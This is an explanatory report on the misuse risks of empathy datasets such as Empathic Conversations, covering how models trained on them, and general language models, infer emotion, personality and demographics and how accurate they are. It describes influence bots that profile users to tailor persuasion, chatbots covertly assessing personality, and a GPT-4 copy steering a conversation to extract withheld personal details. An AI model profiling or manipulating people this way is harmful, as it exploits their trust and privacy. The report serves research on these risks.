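# Misuse of empathy datasets: inferring emotions, demographics and personality for persuasion and manipulative bots

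## What are empathy datasets, and what misuse did their makers warn of?

An empathy dataset is a collection of texts or conversations labelled for emotion or empathy, such as what a writer felt, how caring a reply sounds, or whether one speaker thought the other understood. Researchers use these datasets to train and test models that recognise feelings in text or respond to them. Some datasets also include details about the speakers, such as their income and personality test scores.

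In *Empathic Conversations*, Omitaomu, Tafreshi and colleagues (2022) presented one of the richer empathy datasets, 500 text conversations between paid strangers about distressing news. In their ethics section, they warned that releasing the data might expose private information, because the participants had talked about themselves a good deal. They also warned that somebody might use it to manipulate people, for instance through "a malicious influence bot". An influence bot is an automated account or chatbot used to change people's beliefs or behaviour, often while hiding what it is. They added that people could misuse models trained on the data "to predict empathy, demographics, and personality for persuasion", and wrote that distributing the dataset "with clear requirements" would mitigate this risk.

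The rest of the warning is in the datasheet, a standard questionnaire in which a dataset's makers document where it came from and how others should use it. Asked whether there are tasks the data should not be used for, the makers answered, "The creation of malicious bots."

The datasheet's answer covers less than the warning in the ethics section. A company that infers its customers' personalities to sell them more, under its own name, does what the makers warned of there, but it has not clearly created a malicious bot. The licence might still rule this out, because it limits the data to research. A few lines earlier in the datasheet, the makers mention that the data has already been used in an empathic chatbot. A permitted bot and a forbidden one may therefore share the same training data and differ in what their operators intend.

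### How the conversations came about

The researchers recruited people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where workers do small online tasks for pay. The work ran in stages:

- **Survey.** Each recruit answered questions about demographics and personality, then read five news articles and wrote a reaction to each. Of 110 people who tried this, 92 did it properly and qualified for the next stage. In the end 75 of them held conversations.
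- **Article.** Two workers read the same story from a pool of 100, all about negative events and all chosen because they had moved earlier readers most. One reported a fuel tanker explosion in Mozambique that killed 73 people.
- **Essay.** Each worker rated their own feelings about the story and described them in 300 to 800 characters.
- **Conversation.** The pair then discussed the story by text, for half an hour on average.
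- **Partner's rating.** Each scored the other's empathy from 1 to 7.
- **Turn-by-turn labels.** Later, workers from the same pool read the conversations and scored every turn for empathy, for the strength and direction of the emotion, and for self-disclosure, meaning whether the remark helped a reader to know its writer better.

This produced 1,000 essays and 5,821 labelled turns to go with the 500 conversations. They came from only 75 people, who took part in 13 conversations each on average, and one took part in 88. Five hundred conversations is a respectable amount for studying how people talk about bad news, but anyone training a personality predictor would have a sample of only 75 people.

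The dataset includes those 75 people's scores for personality and lasting empathy, along with their age (19 to 62), gender (44 men and 31 women), income, education and ethnicity (56 are White). The researchers deleted worker IDs, internet addresses and collection times, and read every conversation to look for identifying details. They kept the traits because much of the scientific interest lies in them.

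### What the labels measure

The word "empathy" covers several quantities in this dataset, and they agree with each other less than one might expect.

State empathy is the concern that a person feels at one moment. The researchers measured it with the Batson scale, on which people rate from 1 to 7 how well six words, such as "warm", "tender" and "moved", describe their feelings. The empathy score is the average of the person's own ratings. Eight other words, such as "troubled" and "alarmed", give a separate score for distress, which is being upset oneself. Both the method and the articles come from an earlier project that Buechel, Buffone and colleagues (2018) described in *Modeling Empathy and Distress in Reaction to News Stories*. One of their participants read about a couple's separation, hoped that the two could stay civil for the family's sake, and had an empathy score of 4.8. Another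 mocked a man who had smashed Donald Trump's star on the Hollywood Walk of Fame, and scored 1.0.

Trait empathy is a person's lasting tendency to empathise. It is measured here with the Interpersonal Reactivity Index (IRI), which *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025) describes as a 28-item questionnaire with four dimensions: perspective-taking, fantasy, empathic concern and personal distress. The last two are easy to confuse. *Learning Word Ratings for Empathy and Distress from Document-Level User Responses* (2019) gives the original definitions, in which empathic concern is sympathy for unfortunate others and personal distress is one's own anxiety in tense situations. Someone who admits to having trouble seeing other people's points of view scores lower on perspective-taking, regardless of how they felt about the tanker explosion.

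Perceived empathy is how empathic a speaker seems to their conversation partner. If a worker rates their partner 7 out of 7 for genuine empathy after a chat, the partner's perceived empathy is 7, even if the partner was bored throughout.

Omitaomu and colleagues compared felt and perceived empathy using the correlation r, which runs from -1 through 0 (no straight-line relation) to 1 (a perfect one). The correlation was only 0.125 for the person who opened the conversation and 0.35 for the other person. Outside readers' turn-by-turn scores had no significant relation to what the speaker felt. These numbers are rough because the study had so few people, but they matter for the worry about bots. A bot meant to win trust only has to be perceived as empathic, and people seem to judge a partner empathic without knowing much about what the partner feels.

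The researchers measured personality with a ten-question test, with two questions for each of the Big Five, the traits psychologists most often use to describe how people differ. These are openness (curiosity and a taste for the new), conscientiousness (order and self-discipline), extraversion, agreeableness and emotional stability (the reverse of neuroticism). The test is among the shortest personality tests, so even the "true" scores in the dataset are coarse.

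### Learning to sound empathic, and learning about people

Empathic Conversations is unusual in containing all of this. *The Muddy Waters of Modeling Empathy in Language* (Lahnala, Welch and colleagues, 2025) compared 18 prediction tasks from nine empathy datasets and found that the concept of empathy varied between tasks. Some tasks involve predicting specific components of empathy directly. Others reduce a complicated definition to a single rating, and others use a related label such as emotion. For understanding misuse, a cruder division is more useful, between datasets that record only a person's words and those that also record something else about the person.

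| Dataset | Material | Who judges the empathy | Recorded about the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathic Conversations | 500 conversations, 75 people | The speaker, the partner and outside readers | Big Five, trait empathy, age, gender, income, education, ethnicity |
| EmpatheticDialogues | 24,850 conversations, 810 people | Nobody; the speaker picks an emotion | The emotion only |
| EPITOME | 10,143 posts with replies | Trained outside readers | Nothing beyond the text |
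| EmpathicStories++ | 269 sessions, 41 people | The person who feels it | Big Five, trait empathy, age, gender, face and voice |
| SENSE-7 | 695 conversations, 109 people | The person talking to the chatbot | Trait empathy, age, gender, education, job, attitude to AI |

*Towards Empathetic Open-domain Conversation Models* (Rashkin, Smith and colleagues, 2018) introduced EmpatheticDialogues, the clearest case of a dataset that teaches models an empathetic manner. A worker chose one of 32 emotion words, such as "proud", and told a second worker about a time they had felt that way, such as a promotion after years of trying. The second worker responded without seeing the word. Models then learn to produce the listener's next line. The emotion words can also train a model to name what a speaker is feeling, but the data doesn't include personality or income for a model to predict. Anyone can download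 the dataset, and researchers still build on it. *Distilling Empathy from Large Language Models* (2025) uses 2,000 of its situations, with replies from humans and four language models, and treats the highly rated replies as suitable training material.

*A Computational Approach to Understanding Empathy Expressed in Text-Based Mental Health Support* (Sharma, Miner and colleagues, 2020) presents EPITOME, which includes posts and graded replies from TalkLife, a peer-support network, and from mental health forums on Reddit. Trained workers graded each reply on whether it expresses emotion, shows understanding and explores what the other person has left unsaid. For someone on the verge of an anxiety attack, "I understand how you feel" counts as weak understanding and "This must be terrifying" as strong. The grades apply only to the wording, and Sharma and colleagues note that the person in need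 might perceive the reply differently.

The other two datasets record a lot about their participants. For EmpathicStories++, Shen, Kim and colleagues (2024) put ChatGPT-powered robots in people's homes for a month and filmed 53 hours of participants telling stories from their own lives. In interviews afterwards, 17% of participants raised concerns about privacy or security. In *SENSE-7*, Suh, Le and colleagues (2025) had employees of a large technology company talk to chatbots about their real work and personal problems and rate every reply. The intake survey also asked whether they would disclose personal information to an AI.

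Estimating a trait from text is an ordinary research exercise with records like these. *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* uses the Empathic Conversations essays to classify people as high or low on each part of the IRI, based on what they wrote about the news. The purpose is to study language, not to persuade anyone.

*Talk2AI* (2026) contains persuasive conversations between AI and 770 Italian-speaking participants over four rounds, with the participants' Big Five answers and demographics in a public repository. It is not an empathy dataset, but it would be a better starting point than one for someone who wanted data on both traits and attempts at persuasion.

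### The same methods, for help or for harm

The makers had good reasons for this work. Sharma and colleagues wanted to give feedback to the untrained volunteers who answer people in distress online. They ran their model over 235,000 exchanges and found that most volunteers do not become more empathic with practice, which suggests that feedback could help. Omitaomu and colleagues had in mind uses such as therapy agents for people with self-destructive habits. They also proposed agents that draw on the demographics and personalities of the people in a conversation to express empathy in "more natural and convincing ways".

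The agent in that last proposal is meant to know a person's traits and adjust its words to be more convincing, which is also most of what the ethics section warns about. It is hard to see how anyone could prevent that misuse of the dataset without also preventing the intended use.

Two papers from 2025 raise similar concerns. *From Measurement to Expertise*, on adapting a chatbot's empathy to its context, warns that excessive empathy could be used to exploit vulnerable users. It also mentions "dark empathy", where one party in a conversation covertly steers the other towards something dangerous or unethical. *You Never Know a Person, You Only Know Their Defenses* adds labels for psychological defence mechanisms to an existing set of supportive conversations, and lists stigma, "unwarranted profiling" and surveillance among the possible misuses. The 2022 warning covers both learning too much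 about a person and exploiting their trust.

### The chain behind the warning

For the persuasion scenario to come true, four things have to happen in order.

1. **Data.** Someone obtains conversations together with the speakers' traits and trains a model on them.
2. **Trait inference.** The model estimates the emotions, demographics or personality of a new person from what that person writes.
3. **Tailored message.** The operator, or the bot itself, picks or words a message to fit the estimate.
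4. **Changed belief or behaviour.** The recipient comes to believe or do something that a generic message would not have achieved.

Suppose a woman chats with a friendly account about an earthquake. A model rates her as high in empathic concern, so the account sends her the story of one injured child instead of the casualty figures, and she donates to a charity that does not exist. If the rating was little better than chance, the story was not really tailored to her. And if the casualty figures would have persuaded her just as well, the profile added nothing to an ordinary fraud.

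Omitaomu and colleagues trained models to predict empathy, distress, emotion and self-disclosure, but not personality or demographics, although their warning mentions both. They did not test whether tailoring persuasion to a person's inferred traits works, and they cite no case of anyone trying it with their data. Their warning is a reasonable guess about what a rich dataset might allow.

A bot could also influence someone without profiling them first. It could learn from EmpatheticDialogues or EPITOME how to sound as if it cares, then gain the person's trust and use it. An operator who does want profiles might not need an empathy dataset to build them. If a general-purpose language model can already estimate traits from a conversation, keeping the dataset from that operator would change very little.

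## How well do models trained on empathy datasets predict empathy and personality?

Models trained on Empathic Conversations are fairly good at scoring the empathy in a text. They are worse at predicting how much empathy the writer reports feeling, and worse still at predicting the writer's personality, one of the concerns in the 2022 warning. The personality results come from so few people that even the good results are hard to trust.

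### How the training works

Most researchers in this area use fine-tuning. They take a language model that has already learned from a large amount of general text and train it a little further on a small labelled dataset. The favourite is RoBERTa, a 2019 model whose basic version has about 125 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. That is tiny by current standards. Hasan, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Labels Generated by Large Language Models Help Measure People's Empathy in Vitro*, describe the steps:

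1. RoBERTa splits an essay into word pieces and turns each piece into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning in context. One extra vector, h, stands for the essay as a whole.
2. A final layer turns h into a single predicted score, w·h + b, where w is a list of weights and b is a constant.
3. The training program compares the prediction with the label, for instance the 4.8 that a writer's own answers gave, and squares the difference. It then adjusts w, b and RoBERTa's own parameters slightly to shrink the average squared difference. It goes through the training essays up to 20 times.
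4. The researchers run the finished model on essays they held back, and calculate the correlation r between its predictions and the labels.

The correlation measures only whether the predictions rise and fall with the labels. Hasan and colleagues point out that a model that predicts 1, 2 and 3 for people whose true scores are 5, 6 and 7 gets a perfect r of 1, even though every prediction is four points too low. This error doesn't matter to someone who only wants to rank people, because the order is still correct.

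### What a correlation means for one person

It helps to turn r into a number of people. Suppose the true scores and the predictions follow a joint normal distribution (the bell curve, in two dimensions). Divide the people into an upper and a lower half by their true scores, then do it again by their predicted scores. The share of people who land in the same half both times is

1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

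with the arcsine in radians. The reason is geometric. A prediction with correlation r behaves like the true score mixed with random noise. Plot everyone's true score against the noise, both on the same scale, and the people form a round cloud. One line through its centre divides people by true score, another divides them by prediction, and the angle between the lines is arccos(r). The two divisions disagree only about the people in the two wedges between the lines. Those wedges hold arccos(r)/π of the cloud, and subtracting that from 1 gives the formula.

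A model with r = 0 correctly places 50% of people above or below average, the same as a coin flip. This rises to about 60% with r = 0.30, about 69% with r = 0.56, and about 78% with r = 0.77. So an operator who uses a model with r = 0.30 to decide which of 100 people are more agreeable than average will misjudge about 40 of them.

Errors this frequent matter more for some uses than for others. If an operator has predictions for thousands of people and picks the 10% with the highest predicted scores, r = 0.30 means that this group's true scores average about half a standard deviation above everyone else's. A correlation this weak might be enough for choosing a mailing list, but it is not much use for a bot that has to adapt to the one person it is talking to.

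The formula is only a guide because real scores don't always follow a bell curve. For example, the ratings of perceived empathy in Empathic Conversations cluster near the top of the scale.

### The 2022 baselines

Omitaomu and colleagues published the first results on the dataset as baselines. They fine-tuned RoBERTa on individual conversation turns, and its predictions correlated with outside readers' ratings of empathy at r = 0.771. The results were similar for the strength of emotion (0.814), its direction (0.812) and self-disclosure (0.769). For an older kind of neural network trained on the same turns, the correlation for empathy was only 0.575.

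For the essays, which were labelled with the writers' own reports, RoBERTa reached a correlation of 0.560 for empathy and 0.665 for distress. Perceived empathy was much harder to predict. Omitaomu and colleagues used only the older network for this, and the correlation was 0.268 for ratings given by the person who opened the conversation and 0.115 for those given by the other person. A simple count of a speaker's pronouns had a higher correlation with perceived empathy, 0.468, which they connect with people relating the news to their own lives. The comparison isn't quite fair, since the pronoun figure describes data they already had and the network had to predict new cases. Still, it doesn't suggest that the network had learned much about what makes a partner seem to care.

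The turn-level figures are probably somewhat inflated. Omitaomu and colleagues split the 5,821 turns at random, with 70% for training and 15% for the final test. A conversation has about a dozen labelled turns, so most test turns came from conversations and speakers that also appeared in the training data. If one worker writes effusively about everything, the model can learn to give that worker's style high scores, which wouldn't help with a new speaker. Omitaomu and colleagues also ran each experiment several times and reported the best run.

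Later results give a rough idea of how much the random split matters. The organisers of two competitions trained the same kind of model and tested it on separate conversations. For turn-level empathy, they got 0.660 in 2023 and 0.694 in 2024, compared with 0.771 under the random split. The test material also differed in other ways, so the split may not explain the whole drop.

The makers had no baseline for personality or demographics, but the competitions supplied one for personality.

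### The competitions of 2023 and 2024

WASSA, a research workshop on emotion, opinion and social media, ran a "shared task" on empathy for several years. This is a competition in which every team gets the same data and the organisers score their predictions on a held-back test set. The 2023 and 2024 rounds used Empathic Conversations and extensions of it, and two of the dataset's makers, João Sedoc and Shabnam Tafreshi, helped to organise both. They were inviting teams to build models that predict personality within two years of warning that models could do this for persuasion. They had research reasons for it, and without the competitions there would be far less evidence on whether the warning was realistic.

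In *Findings of WASSA 2023 Shared Task on Empathy, Emotion and Personality Detection*, Barriere, Sedoc and colleagues (2023) describe a shared task with 21 teams and five tracks. The tracks covered empathy and emotion in single conversation turns, state empathy and distress in essays, emotions in essays, the Big Five personality traits, and trait empathy. The test set had 50 conversations and 100 essays. They also repeat the misuse warning, giving the example of political ads that draw on empathy to influence votes or donations.

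*Findings of WASSA 2024 Shared Task on Empathy and Personality Detection* (Giorgi, Sedoc and colleagues, 2024) describes a shared task in which 14 teams took part. The organizers dropped the tracks on essay emotions and trait empathy, and added a track on perceived empathy and conversations between people and a chatbot. The test set had 34 people, 67 conversations and 83 essays.

The best teams of 2024 averaged 0.626 on the turn-level track, 0.453 on state empathy and distress, 0.300 on personality and 0.193 on perceived empathy. The table breaks these averages down where possible.

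| What the model predicts | Who supplied the true score | 2022, makers' own model | 2023, best team | 2024, best team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy in one turn | Outside readers | 0.771 | 0.708 | 0.582 |
| State empathy, from an essay | The writer | 0.560 | 0.415 | 0.523 |
| Distress, from an essay | The writer | 0.665 | 0.421 | 0.395 |
| Perceived empathy | The partner | 0.268 and 0.115 | no track | 0.193 |
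| Big Five, average | The writer | no model | 0.252 | 0.300 |
| Trait empathy, average | The writer | no model | 0.154 | no track |

The columns have different test sets, so a fall from one year to the next doesn't mean the models got worse. The differences between the rows are more informative. Models do best where strangers judged the text, and much worse where the true score is a lasting trait or the partner's opinion. None of the four teams that tried to predict perceived empathy in 2024 got a statistically significant result, so chance alone could easily have produced their correlations.

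In both years the organisers' own RoBERTa model beat every team on state empathy and distress, averaging 0.555 in 2023 and 0.553 in 2024. The model had no special design, but the organisers had also trained it on essays from earlier rounds, and Giorgi and colleagues think this extra data explains its lead. More essays of the same kind therefore seem to improve predictions of state empathy more than a cleverer method does.

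The team that came first on this track in 2024 may not have needed the training data. *RU at WASSA 2024 Shared Task* (Kong and Moon, 2024) describes an approach that relies on well-worded instructions to a large language model, and Hasan and colleagues list it among the methods that involve no training.

### Personality: two good numbers from 34 people

The best personality result came from a team called amsqr, whose correlations averaged 0.300 across five traits: 0.170 for openness, 0.303 for conscientiousness, -0.272 for extraversion, 0.540 for agreeableness and 0.757 for emotional stability. The negative correlation means the system tended to rank extraverts below introverts. Only the results for agreeableness and emotional stability were statistically significant.

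In a test on only 34 people, a correlation has to be above about 0.34 to be significant at the usual 5% level. For agreeableness, the 95% confidence interval (the range of true values that fit the result reasonably well) runs from about 0.25 to 0.74. For conscientiousness, it runs from just below zero to 0.58, so the system might predict that trait quite well or not at all.

The 0.757 for emotional stability is harder to dismiss, because luck alone would hardly ever produce it, even with 34 people. By the formula, it would mean placing about 77% of people in the correct half. But the team did not publish a description of its system, and Giorgi and colleagues say it is unclear how the system got these results. No other entry came close. The 2023 winner reached 0.317 for the same trait, on different test data. Researchers would need to repeat the result on new people before anyone could rely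 on it.

As a baseline in both competitions, the organisers used an existing personality model trained on the Facebook posts of 66,732 people who had also filled in personality questionnaires. On other Facebook users, it reached correlations between 0.35 and 0.43, depending on the trait. On the WASSA essays in 2023, its average correlation was -0.005. In 2024, the organisers gave it all of each person's essays and conversations together, and the average was 0.133.

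A model trained on nearly a thousand times as many people as Empathic Conversations contains did no better than guessing when given one short essay about bad news. Barriere and colleagues suggest that the change of material caused this, since people write differently about a disaster than about their own weekend. The amount of text matters too. Giorgi and colleagues note that earlier work on social media used at least 1,000 words per person. An essay of 300 to 800 characters is perhaps 50 to 150 words, and the average conversation adds about 250.

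The labels are also noisy. With only two questions per trait, one careless answer can change a person's score a lot, which limits how well any model can appear to do. If half of the variation in people's scores came from their real traits and half from this noise, a model that predicted everyone's real trait perfectly would still only reach r = √0.5, or about 0.71. A low correlation can therefore understate what a model has learned about a person. But the noise also makes the model harder to train, because it has to learn from the same scores.

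Someone who wanted a good personality predictor would do better with a dataset like the Facebook one. Empathic Conversations has few participants, and all of them are paid workers in the United States who wrote in English and knew they were supposed to react to upsetting news.

### Results since 2024

WASSA next met in March 2026, and its proceedings, the Association for Computational Linguistics' *15th Workshop on Computational Approaches to Subjectivity, Sentiment and Social Media Analysis* (2026), contain 23 papers but no competition on empathy. The newer results come from two 2025 papers by overlapping teams. Both test models of state empathy on the 83 essays from 2024, and neither predicts personality.

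In the study of machine-made labels described above, Hasan and colleagues had a large language model score the training essays. Where its score was far from the writer's, they replaced the writer's score with the model's before fine-tuning RoBERTa. Their best run reached 0.648, against 0.629 for the 2024 organisers, but the median of the five runs with that set-up was only 0.548. They also asked GPT-4 to fill in the Batson scale on the writer's behalf, and it reached 0.581 without training on the dataset.

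*UPLME* (Hasan, Hossain and colleagues, 2025) trains a model to predict both a score and how uncertain that score is, so that labels that look unreliable count for less in training. The best run reached 0.634 and the median run 0.623, but the typical error was still about 1.3 points on a scale from 1 to 7. When the same design was trained and tested on judging how similar two personal stories are in empathic terms, the best run reached only 0.301.

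The differences between 0.629, 0.634 and 0.648 are too small to show steady progress, because with 83 essays the 95% confidence interval around 0.648 runs from about 0.50 to 0.76. The true interval is probably wider, since some people wrote more than one of the essays. The results establish only that fine-tuned models reach a correlation of around 0.6 on state empathy, which is enough to place roughly 70% of writers correctly above or below the median.

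Reusing small datasets in new versions can also inflate test scores, because a model may be trained on essays it is later tested on. Hasan and colleagues found that 44 of the 100 test essays from 2023 are also in the 2024 validation data. To show the effect, they trained a model on the 2024 data, including those essays, and tested it on the 2023 set. It scored 0.576, beating the published record of 0.563.

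### Scoring a text and knowing its writer

A high score for turn-level empathy shows that a model can predict how a remark comes across to readers, not what the speaker felt. The label is the average of three readers' ratings of a remark. The readers knew only what was in the conversation, so a model given the same text can in principle match them. The readers did not agree very well with each other. Omitaomu and colleagues calculated Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect agreement, 0 is chance) conversation by conversation and got 0.274 for empathy. They note that they could have raised it above 0.7 by filtering out the readers who deviated most, which they call "alpha hacking". A model can still predict the average well, because averaging reduces the effect of any one reader's quirks.

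In the 2024 data, Hasan and colleagues found two essays whose apparent empathy differed sharply from their writers' self-reported scores. One person wrote about a war, "my heart just breaks for the people that are affected by this", and mourned the children who had died, but their own answers gave an empathy score of 1.0, the lowest possible. Another person summarised a mining disaster in China in a few flat sentences and scored 7.0, the highest. The language models Llama 3 and GPT-4 scored the first essay above 6 and the second below 2.

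Llama and GPT-4 agreed closely with each other across the 1,000 training essays, with an alpha of 0.80. Their agreement with the writers' scores was only 0.27 for Llama and 0.19 for GPT-4. Hasan and colleagues conclude that many of the writers' scores are wrong, because paid workers rush or click without reading. As evidence, they showed three co-authors both scores for the 20 essays with the largest disagreements, without saying where each score came from. The majority preferred the language model's score for 18 of the 20.

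Some of those workers surely did click at random. But the co-authors had to choose the score that best matched the empathy expressed in the essay, which favours the language model whether or not the writer told the truth. Someone badly shaken by the mining disaster might still write a dry summary of it, and someone who felt nothing might know what people usually write about dead children and produce it for the fee. Three people who have only the essay can't tell what its writer felt.

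A model that goes by the wording will misjudge anyone whose words and feelings differ. This hardly matters for research on how empathy sounds, but it matters a lot for persuasion, because the operator wants to know what will move the reader. The model may also misjudge some groups more than others. When Hasan and colleagues compared Llama's scores with the writers' own, agreement was similar for men and women but fell below zero for Hispanic or Latino writers. The data included few such writers, and the writers' scores are themselves unreliable, so the result is better treated as a reason to check for bias than as a measurement of it.

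Training a model to predict one kind of empathy rarely makes it better at predicting another. Lahnala and colleagues trained a RoBERTa model on each of their 18 tasks, which include the turn-level ratings in Empathic Conversations. They then trained each model further on each of the other tasks, for 306 combinations in all. The earlier training rarely improved results significantly and often made them worse. An operator whose model scores caring language well can't assume it will also be good at identifying people who are easily moved.

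## What can general-purpose language models infer about a person from conversation?

General-purpose language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, can often infer a stranger's country and gender from ordinary messages, so someone who wants to profile people doesn't need to train a model first. These models are much less reliable at inferring age, personality and unstated feelings. Keeping an empathy dataset from misusers would therefore do little to prevent trait inference, although labelled data still has uses that a general model doesn't replace.

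### How a model guesses without special training

Language models learn to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text, which requires picking up which words tend to occur together. Many of those patterns reflect who wrote the text. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a commuter who complains online about always getting stuck "waiting for a hook turn". The comment doesn't name a city, but GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, placed the writer in Melbourne, where this traffic manoeuvre is particularly common.

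An operator can profile someone by giving the model that person's messages and asking a question about the writer. The model produces the answer that best fits the messages, based on patterns it learned in training. Researchers call this zero-shot inference because the operator supplies no labelled examples and the model's parameters don't change. Some clues come from the topic. For example, a question about a particular university entrance exam suggests the writer's age and country. Other clues come from wording, and a person who counts money in lakhs (hundreds of thousands) is probably South Asian. Style, such as punctuation and formality, is usually weaker evidence, but it is present in every message.

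Staab and colleagues tested how well language models could infer personal attributes from the comments of 520 Reddit users. The researchers spent about 112 hours reading the 5,814 comments themselves to work out eight attributes, including age, income and place of birth. GPT-4's first guess matched theirs 85.5% of the time, at roughly a hundredth of the cost. It did best on sex (97.8%) and worst on income (62.5%), with location at 86.2%.

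The 85.5% covers only about a quarter of the possible answers. Eight attributes for 520 people make 4,160 answers, and the researchers scored only the 1,066 that they were fairly sure of themselves. GPT-4 was very good at finding what a patient reader could also find, but its accuracy on the rest wasn't measured. On a dataset from PAN, a yearly author-profiling competition, GPT-4 also beat all the earlier approaches by a wide margin.

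### Country, gender and age from ChatGPT histories

For *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, Zaman and Garimella (2026) used complete ChatGPT histories that people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan donated in February 2026. The donors also gave their age, gender and country, so the researchers could check a model's guesses against those details and not just a reader's opinion. Of the 1.24 million messages, 34.5% contained personal information, most often about work, study or habits. The median user had disclosed some within the first 14% of their history.

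Zaman and Garimella tested what a model could infer without explicit self-descriptions. They used Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run), to flag messages in which people described their own age, gender, family role, religion or ethnicity, and removed those messages. The same model then guessed the country, gender and age bracket of 1,057 people from the remaining messages.

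The results are in weighted F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines two kinds of accuracy. Take the women. Precision is the share of people labelled as women who really are women, here 0.76. Recall is the share of the actual women whom the model found, here 0.50. F1 is

2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

which comes to about 0.6 for women and 0.84 for men. It is low whenever either precision or recall is low. Weighted F1 is the average across groups, with each group counted by its size. With 360 women and 697 men, the average is 0.76.

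| What the model guesses | Always guessing the largest group | Simpler model trained on the donors' data | Llama, first 5% of the history | Llama, whole history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.26 | 0.52 | 0.70 | 0.86 |
| Gender | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| Age bracket | 0.23 | 0.48 | 0.41 | 0.51 |

Zaman and Garimella trained a conventional statistical model on the donors' own messages and demographics (third column). Llama beat it on all three attributes without any such training, by a large margin for country and a small one for age. An operator who downloaded Llama would therefore have done better than one who used labelled data to train this conventional model.

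After 5% of a donor's history, Llama already had about three quarters of its final advantage over always guessing the largest group for country and gender. That is perhaps fifty messages, since donors averaged roughly a thousand each.

A weighted F1 of 0.76 for gender is also less impressive than it sounds, because two thirds of the donors were men. A program that labelled everyone a man would be correct for 66% of them, compared with 76% for Llama.

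The country result has a different problem, because the filter's list didn't include place of residence. Zaman and Garimella write in their introduction that they also removed place names, but their methods section describes using the name-finding tool only to count disclosures, and the tool worked only on English text. Some histories may therefore have kept fairly direct hints about where the user lived. Brazilians who write in Portuguese also reveal their country in every message.

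Conversation is one of several good sources for profiling a person. For 212 of the Indian donors, the researchers also had Google and YouTube histories and more survey answers. From the ChatGPT logs, Llama scored 0.78 for education, 0.71 for religion, 0.56 for income and 0.52 for 2024 vote. YouTube searches were better for religion (0.83) and Google searches for income (0.62).

None of this requires a very large model, although size helps. In the Reddit test, Llama 2 got 51% right with 7 billion parameters and 66% with 70 billion. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) reports a similar trend within model families but not between them. For example, a 12-billion-parameter Gemma 4 did better than a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3. Models of that size can run on a good home computer.

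### Who the model gets wrong

Llama's mistakes were systematic. It labelled 165 of the 360 women as men, but only 56 of the 697 men as women. It didn't correctly identify the age group of any of the 59 people aged 45 or over. It got the country right for 95% of Indians, 81% of Brazilians, 75% of Nigerians and 53% of Pakistanis. It failed to identify the country of about 200 people, and for 113 of them it answered the United States or the United Kingdom, where none of the donors lived.

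Llama also wrote a short explanation with each guess. Zaman and Garimella read 600 of these and found four recurring stereotypes:

- Technical topics suggest a man.
- Technical skill suggests a Westerner.
- Fluent English suggests an American.
- Up-to-date interests suggest someone young.

A model's explanation isn't always a true account of what produced its answer. Here, though, the errors are where these stereotypes would put them.

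A longer history hardly corrected such mistakes for the women. Llama recognised 46% of them from a quarter of their history and 50% from all of it. One possible reason is that it treats related clues as independent. Suppose that, in the text a model learned from, a question about Linux is twice as likely to come from a man as from a woman. If each question counts as fresh evidence, ten of them multiply the odds that the writer is a man by 2 to the power of 10, or about 1,000. But if the writer is a woman who looks after servers for a living, all ten questions follow from her job and should count roughly once. Nobody has shown that Llama calculates this way internally, but any system that does will become more confident as the history grows, whether or not it is right.

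### Personality depends on what the person is asked

In *Benchmarking Personality Inference in Large Language Models Using Real-World Conversations*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2025) had four models infer personality from transcripts of interviews with 555 American adults about recent emotional and social experiences. They compared the models' scores with the answers that 518 of these people had given on a ten-question personality test. The highest correlation was 0.27, for a single question about whether the person tends to be lazy. The highest for a whole trait was 0.25, for conscientiousness.

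The models had plenty of text, with transcripts averaging almost 3,000 words, at least twenty times the length of an essay in Empathic Conversations. Asking the models to reason step by step did not consistently improve their results. Adding a newer model, GPT-5 Mini, did not raise the maximum the team had already reported in *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?* (Zhu, Jin and Coifman, 2025).

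Matšenas, Lello and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Assess Personality?*, got much better results with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Their 33 participants had 20 short conversations with the model, four for each trait, and then filled in a 50-question test. The correlations between the model's estimates and the test scores ranged from 0.38 for agreeableness to 0.58 for extraversion.

The two studies differ in several ways that could explain the gap:

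- **The questions.** Matšenas and colleagues designed theirs to bring out particular traits, for instance by asking whether the person would rather be alone or call a friend after an exhausting day. Zhu and colleagues had interviews about events, which may say more about someone's week than about their character. One participant described a week full of recruitment events and friends. A model scored this person's extraversion at 4.5 out of 5, but their own answers gave 2.0.
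- **The text.** Zhu and colleagues deleted punctuation and common function words before giving the transcripts to the models. The usual English word list for their software includes "I" and "not", so "I did not enjoy the party" would turn into "enjoy party".
- **The test.** Ten questions give noisier scores than fifty, which holds the correlation down.
- **The number of people.** With 33 participants, the 95% confidence interval for agreeableness runs from about 0.04 to 0.64, so part of the difference may be luck.

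An earlier experiment suggests that the chatbot's questions matter a great deal. In *Large Language Models Can Infer Personality from Free-Form User Interactions*, Peters, Cerf and Matz (2024) had 566 people exchange 15 messages each with a chatbot built on GPT-4. They varied what the chatbot was trying to do and kept the model and the 60-question personality test the same. The table compares their results with those of the other two studies. Its last column uses the formula from the previous section to convert each correlation into the share of people the model would correctly place above or below average.

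| Study | What the person was doing | Correlation with the person's own answers | Placed in the correct half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peters and colleagues | Using an ordinary helpful assistant | 0.117 on average | 54% |
| Peters and colleagues | Chatting with a bot that wanted to get to know them | 0.218 on average | 57% |
| Peters and colleagues | Chatting with a bot that was assessing their personality | 0.443 on average | 65% |
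| Zhu and colleagues | Telling an interviewer about recent events | 0.25 at best | 58% at best |
| Matšenas and colleagues | Answering questions designed for each trait | 0.38 to 0.58 | 62% to 70% |

The participants knew they were talking to an AI, but not that it was assessing them. They found the conversation about as natural and pleasant as the one with the bot designed only to get to know them. This matters for influence bots because their operators decide what the bots ask, whereas a company that has only old customer-service logs is closer to the first row of the table. Staab and colleagues tried something similar in a simulation with two copies of GPT-4. One steered the conversation to discover the other's home, age and sex, and guessed right 59% of the time even though the other had instructions not to reveal them.

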